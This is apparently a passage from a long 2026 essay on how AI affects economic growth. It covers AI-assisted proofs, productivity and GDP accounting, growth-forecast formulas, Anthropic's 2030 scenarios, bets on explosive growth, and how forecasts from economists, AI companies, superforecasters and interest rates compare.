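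People posed the conjecture and proved many partial results before AI supplied the missing construction. OpenAI released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, so AI also made it possible to verify the result without waiting for human referees.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes the zeros of a function that determines how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Here too, people contributed the question and more than 160 years of mathematics around it, including many theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true. The proof immediately made all of these theorems unconditional.

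Experts were more closely involved in Google DeepMind's work on cryptography, announced in early November. They guided AI agents that, within weeks, found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One weakness lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns breaking many such keys together by factoring the large numbers behind them.

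*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar results from 2026 in software. AI translated Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws of one kind in the Linux operating system, and drafted repairs. As with proofs in Lean, a computer could do much of the checking by running the translated program or trying to exploit the flaws.

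The cost of such work may soon matter little. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. But few businesses sell more because of the Riemann hypothesis, and most software already worked within the limits implied by the Unique Games Conjecture, since nobody had a method that beat them. These proofs are therefore very weak evidence of how much AI has added to output, though they are strong evidence of what it can discover.

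### Laboratories, clinics and thin papers

Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work. An AI can read the literature, write analysis code and suggest an experiment within minutes, but cells still take days to grow, and somebody has to handle the samples.

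Clinical work is slower still. Suppose one in ten drugs entering human trials reaches patients, and the trials take seven years. An AI that chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate to one in five would double the number of new drugs from the same trials, but none of the additional drugs would appear for seven years. So today's GDP includes almost none of the value of the drugs that today's AI is helping to discover.

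Finding new uses for existing drugs could be quicker. Genewein and colleagues mention systems in which several AI agents propose such uses and compete to find the best. Doctors already know how safe these drugs are, so researchers may be able to skip the earliest trials, but they still have to show that the drug works against the new disease.

The number of research papers, by contrast, has grown quickly. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (arXiv, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI and reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, then a record (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher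 Education, 2026). But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. The limit may have slowed the increase, though one month is too little to tell.

Doubling the number of papers in two years means growth of about 41 percent a year. If each paper still contained as much new knowledge, research would be accelerating dramatically, but the moderators' complaint suggests that papers now contain less. Splitting one finding into three papers triples the count without adding knowledge, and it takes up more of readers' time. If a scientist can read 200 papers a year, doubling the number published halves the share of the field they can follow, unless AI helps them choose.

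### Data centres in the GDP figures

The latest full-year productivity figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for 2025, look ordinary. In private businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the American economy, output per unit of labour rose 1.5 percent. Just over half of that increase came from total factor productivity (TFP), which grew no faster than its average since 1987. Additional equipment and software accounted for most of the rest. If AI had already made workers much more productive, at least one of these components should be unusually large.

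A small effect could still be hidden in these figures. If annual TFP growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its average, it would take about 16 years of data to distinguish a lasting rise of half a point from chance, but a rise of five points would be obvious within a year. So the figures rule out an AI boom as large as those in the more dramatic growth models, but they can't distinguish a useful new technology from one with no effect.

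AI also affects GDP before anyone uses it, because companies spend money on building it. Statisticians add up household consumption $C$, investment $I$, government purchases $G$ and exports $X$, and subtract imports $M$:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. Comparing the full $10 billion with GDP growth would greatly overstate how much the economy depends on AI.

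The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or somewhat under $100 billion a year. The construction boom is set to be among the largest in peacetime American history, but most of the money goes on imports. Rising share prices have added about the same amount, because shareholders who feel richer spend more, bringing the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs that AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large".

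These are increases in the level of GDP, not in its annual growth rate. Spending on data centres adds to growth only while it is rising. If the part of the spending that stays in the country rises from $100 billion to $200 billion in a year, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If it then stays at $200 billion, it adds nothing the following year, and if it falls back to $100 billion, it subtracts about 0.3 points. Falling share prices could also reverse the gain from shareholders' spending.

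Productivity gains from using AI would last longer than the boost to GDP from building data centres. An accounting firm that learns to prepare twice as many tax returns with the same staff can still do so after construction stops. The investment might eventually lead to such gains, but a rise in GDP during construction doesn't show that it will, because building data centres that nobody ever used would have raised GDP by much the same amount.

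Some of the boost may also have come at the expense of other projects, though these losses are harder to see than new data centres. An electrician who wires a data centre can't wire a factory at the same time, and a company that pays more for electricity may put off its own expansion.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the benefit of a free chatbot. If 100 million Americans would each pay $20 a month for a service they get free, it is worth $24 billion a year to them, or slightly less than 0.1 percent of US GDP. GDP includes only what the company earns from advertising or selling other products.

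New products cause a different problem. A family that used to pay a tutor $3,000 a year might switch to an AI tutor for $240. If the child learns just as much, the price of tutoring has in effect fallen by 92 percent. But statisticians usually treat the two as different products, so their price index may not record the fall. The family's lower spending can then appear in the figures as less tutoring instead of cheaper tutoring.

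Quality is hard to measure for the same reason. A chatbot subscription may cost $20 a month for years while the model behind it improves greatly. Suppose households spend 0.1 percent of GDP on AI services and the price index shows no change. If the quality-adjusted price halves every year, as in Zhu's index, GDP growth is understated by about 0.07 percentage points. If it falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for a fixed level of ability, growth is understated by about 0.26 points.

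Businesses also buy a great deal of AI. Statisticians subtract these purchases as a cost, so the benefit should appear in the value of what the businesses sell. This works well for a car factory but poorly for a hospital. If AI helps a hospital diagnose more patients correctly but the hospital sends the same bills as before, measured output may not change.

GDP leaves out work that people do for themselves. Someone who uses AI to prepare their own tax return, instead of paying an accountant $300, gets the same return and has $300 left to spend on something else. They are better off, but GDP falls by the amount of the fee and rises only by what they spend on other things. The same is true when people use AI to plan a holiday, fix a boiler or settle a dispute with a landlord.

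GDP can also overstate AI's benefits, because it doesn't subtract wear on equipment. If chips last three years, a company with $300 billion of them has to spend about $100 billion a year to keep the same number running. GDP includes the part of that spending that goes to domestic production, although the company ends up no better equipped. Spending to replace old encryption keys also counts as output, but it mostly restores the security that people had before AI found the flaws.

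These omissions could hide a growth boom only if AI's unrecorded benefits were rising quickly. To hide one percentage point of growth in the US economy of just over $30 trillion, they would have to rise by more than $300 billion in a single year, or about $2,300 per household. Some people may already get that much from a free chatbot. To hide five points, they would have to rise by more than $11,000 per household every year.

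## Scenarios, forecasts and bets for the next decade

National accounts don't yet show how much AI will add to growth, so forecasters multiply estimates of how much work AI can affect, how much it saves on that work, and how quickly firms adopt it. Disagreements about these estimates compound, which is one reason forecasts differ so widely.

### One formula, a tenfold difference

Suppose a company spends 10 percent of its costs on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of half of that bookkeeping by 30 percent. Total costs fall by 1.5 percent. A result called Hulten's theorem extends this arithmetic to the whole economy. For small changes, TFP rises by the sum of all such savings, each weighted by its share of spending:

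$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of work that AI can affect, $d$ is the share of that work for which firms use AI, and $a$ is the saving when they do.

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reused it with their own inputs. Both sets of inputs in the table come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

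| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of it that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but together they produce a tenfold difference. When the Kent Clark Center asked economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over ten years, Acemoglu's answer began "Huge uncertainty".

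The formula cannot predict explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task for free, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a one-time gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for ten years. The formula treats AI as a way to do today's work more cheaply, whereas the models that predict the fastest growth treat it as a workforce that can keep expanding.

Both forecasts also predate the AI agents of 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of work and firms used it for 10 percent of the affected tasks. With the paper's middle assumption about savings, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected in a decade. This is only a rough check, because the 10 percent comes from surveys of how many firms use AI, and a firm that uses AI to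 review some of its contracts may still review most of them without it.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published that paper in September 2026. Its authors include Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, whose other work on growth is independent of the company. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI looking important, and the 14 percent figure is based on how people use Claude. But the paper states its assumptions in full and attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

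| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

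GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also install more equipment. In the substantial scenario, AI raises the return from renting out capital by 4.6 percent. Under the model's assumptions, each 1 percent rise in that return increases the amount of capital by 3 percent. The resulting 14 percent or so of extra capital adds between 5 and 6 percent to GDP, on top of the 3 percent from TFP. Unemployment slightly reduces the total gain.

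The scenarios differ most in how quickly firms adopt AI. In mid-2026, AI was doing an estimated 1.4 percent of all work. That share would have to multiply by 2.4 every year to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, as in the extreme scenario. In the modest scenario, it would grow by only about 35 percent a year. Spending on AI has grown faster than either rate, but a firm that doubles its spending on AI doesn't necessarily give it twice as much work.

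Growth of 15 percent might not last long, either. The model covers only cognitive work, which about 62 percent of workers do. If adoption in the extreme scenario continued on the same curve, AI would be doing 57 percent of all work by the start of 2033, and little cognitive work would remain for it to take over. Robots could extend the boom, but the model doesn't include them, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

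### Why faster research adds so little

Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that faster research contributes almost nothing to growth, even in the extreme scenario. This is because they assume that the share of GDP spent on research follows a preset path, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, so is the research budget, and annual TFP growth rises from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent.

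In the extreme scenario, the research budget ends up 32 percent larger. Ideas get harder to find, so even if the budget stayed that much larger forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10 percent larger than without AI. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 percent larger.

In this model, new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI. The researchers set AI's improvement in advance, so the savings they assume must already include any speedup from AI helping to develop itself. The model therefore can't produce the feedback that drives growth in the work of Davidson and colleagues, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably a lower bound. If METR is right that AI has already made Anthropic's models improve faster, the effect would appear in this model as a quicker move towards the extreme scenario, not as a contribution from research.

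The model also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes and any shortage of customers. These could all make growth slower than in the scenarios.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas, who consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, accept that a standard growth model can easily produce an explosion. They doubt that its assumptions will hold in practice, and list five that all have to:

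- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of on scarce resources or on work that still needs a person.
- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

They also recommend thinking about how well off people will be before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30, which sounds much less plausible than "16.6 percent".

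This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but intuition about how large an economy can become comes from countries that grow by 2 percent a year. Few people in China in 1978 would have guessed that their economy could become 17 times as large in thirty years. The same arithmetic also makes the baseline look less cautious, because if growth stayed at 2 percent for five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for the economy to double in fifteen years.

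Not all five conditions seem necessary. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no help from research, and Trammell and Korinek also found that automating production could be enough. Cyberattacks would have to do more damage each year to keep growth down. A single attack that cut output by 3 percent would lower growth that year and raise it the next, as the economy recovered.

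Requiring several conditions at once can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI capable enough to automate most jobs quickly would probably also be good at research and at defending computers.

The first two conditions are harder to dismiss. For example, the explosive growth in Potlogea and Ho's simulations depended on extremely fast automation. Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to the economy differs from adding a million workers, and so far their argument is stronger, since AI still can't do most whole jobs reliably. But they consider the period up to about 2040, and AI could become much more reliable long before then.

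### Who would buy the output

The third condition raises an old worry about automation, that workers will have no wages to spend if machines do all the work. Imas examines this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing and coconut gathering, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The owners can eat only so much, so most of the machines stand idle.

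In the model behind this story, firms produce only what people want to buy. Output is

$$Y = \frac{b}{1-c}$$

where $b$ is spending that doesn't depend on income and $c$ is the average share of each additional dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners 20. If workers receive 60 percent of income, $c$ is 0.62, and with $b$ at 38, output is 100. Suppose AGI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Now $c$ is only 0.235. Lower prices raise $b$ to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and output falls to 52 even though the economy could produce far more than before.

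The result depends on how much more people would buy at lower prices. If $b$ doubled, output would fall by less than 1 percent. With labour's share at 45 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, a 28 percent increase in $b$ would be enough to prevent any fall.

This version also ignores investment, though owners can invest the money they save. When Imas adds investment, it would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output steady, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects. But the fastest growth forecasts assume very high investment. Binder's energy estimates assume that people save 30 to 50 percent of GDP, and Singapore invested more than 40 percent. For a time, owners who wanted no more fish could pay for power plants, chip factories and robots, and those industries would buy from one another.

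Investors would still need to expect eventual demand for the final product. Imas thinks they probably would, because people have always found new things to want, and governments could give citizens a share of the profits through something like Alaska's state investment fund. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably wouldn't make it negative.

In a related model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, the process is more gradual. Automation lowers wages, so workers save less and the capital stock shrinks, which leaves later generations poorer. Here too, governments or the owners of capital could prevent that outcome by saving in workers' place.

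### Bets on growth

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet on his view, putting up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, counting only humans, is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier.

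At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so 20 percent is neither side's forecast. The odds can also be a poor guide to the bettors' forecasts because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. If a dollar were worth half as much to someone after such growth, they should bet on it only if they thought its chance was above one-third. This may matter less to MacAskill, since his winnings would go to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks.

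EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Robin Hanson backs Moll's side, though his models have the economy doubling in 18 months or less once machines replace people. He presumably doubts that machines will replace people by 2033.

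The bet covers a short period and sets a high threshold for growth. If GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year for seven years, it would more than double, and Moll would still win. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might not settle the bet in 2030, because its 15 percent growth rate includes population growth.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet that allows more time. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak in any year before 2043. That is the usual threshold for explosive growth, and energy use is included in case GDP figures don't capture the change.

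One forecast will be easy to check much sooner. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026), Musk guessed on 30 September 2026 that American GDP would grow by more than 3.3 percent in 2027, well above most forecasts. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.2 percent. Musk had earlier predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. Growth of 3.5 percent in 2027 would confirm his newer guess but lend little support to the earlier one.

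### Economists, AI companies and superforecasters

Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth and sorted them by who made them. Nearly all the economists expect an effect of less than 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expect a far larger one. The table also includes several views reported by Moll and Imas and by EconoTimes.

| Who | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
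| Gad Levanon, economist | 3–4% | to 2031, without a recession |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | next 10 to 15 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | no date given |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 30% or more | the decade ahead |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | 100% | the 2030s |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first two rows give what the forecasters consider likely, while the others mostly describe what could happen. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both used the word "could". An economist who expects 3 percent might agree that 15 percent is possible.

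Much of the difference disappeared when researchers asked everyone the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent in all five groups, compared with about 2 percent in official and private forecasts. So the AI insiders who make headlines aren't typical even of staff at their own companies. The economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent, and thought such progress could raise growth considerably.

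Growth forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the Anthropic model projected that GDP would be 8 percent higher by 2030, which works out to average growth of about 3.3 percent a year. When the other survey asked the public to forecast growth directly, the figure was 2.5 percent. People may not see what their own expectations about AI imply for the economy, or they may sensibly allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

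EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of each group in another of the institute's surveys expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Anthropic's Jack Clark disagreed and suggested that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by then. Anthropic's extreme scenario would put GDP at roughly that level in today's prices.

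Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have been more sceptical than AI experts for years. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked 89 of them and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median expert said 25 percent. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up, 22 people from both camps spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to state the other side's case, but their forecasts didn't converge.

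Matt Clancy, who took the sceptical side in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, concludes in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) that the arguments are too weak to overcome people's initial beliefs. Suppose two forecasters see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. One who gave explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance should move to about 5 percent, and one who gave it 25 percent should move to 40. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 percentage points to about 35.

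Past accuracy is one way to choose between them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that AI models would score 32 percent on a difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, and they had reached 94 percent by September.

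This is good reason to distrust superforecasters when they expect AI to improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, because $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and economists who expected ordinary growth in 2025 were right even as AI beat most predictions. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that sceptics now have the burden of proof, since AI revenue growth would have to slow dramatically for AI's effects to take many decades. It also notes that economists in the institute's survey projected growth of just 3.5 percent by 2050, even assuming that AI advances quickly. That forecast looks hard to defend if "quickly" means AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, unless one thinks weak links limit growth severely.

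### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer a forecast from people with much more at stake than a survey answer. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, lenders could charge more, and interest rates would rise. In the standard model the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

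$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11.

Rates would rise less if investors merely thought a boom was possible. In the same model, a 20 percent chance that growth averages 10 percent instead of 2 percent over the next decade raises the ten-year real rate by about 1.2 percentage points. A 5 percent chance raises it by 0.3 points. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2 percent in 2025, so bond investors weren't expecting explosive growth within ten years, though they may have allowed for a small chance of it.

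Interest rates are much less useful for telling the milder forecasts apart. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5 to about 7 percent, and government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily move rates by that much. Workers who feared for their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down just as AI was raising growth. A rise in rates wouldn't necessarily be good news, because people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe would also have little reason to save.

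Technology companies seem to expect much faster growth than bond investors do, but they could reasonably invest heavily in AI without thinking such growth is likely. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify about $1 trillion of investment in AI. A company might still make a large investment for a modest chance of enormous profits, or because it fears losing its existing business to a rival that invests more.
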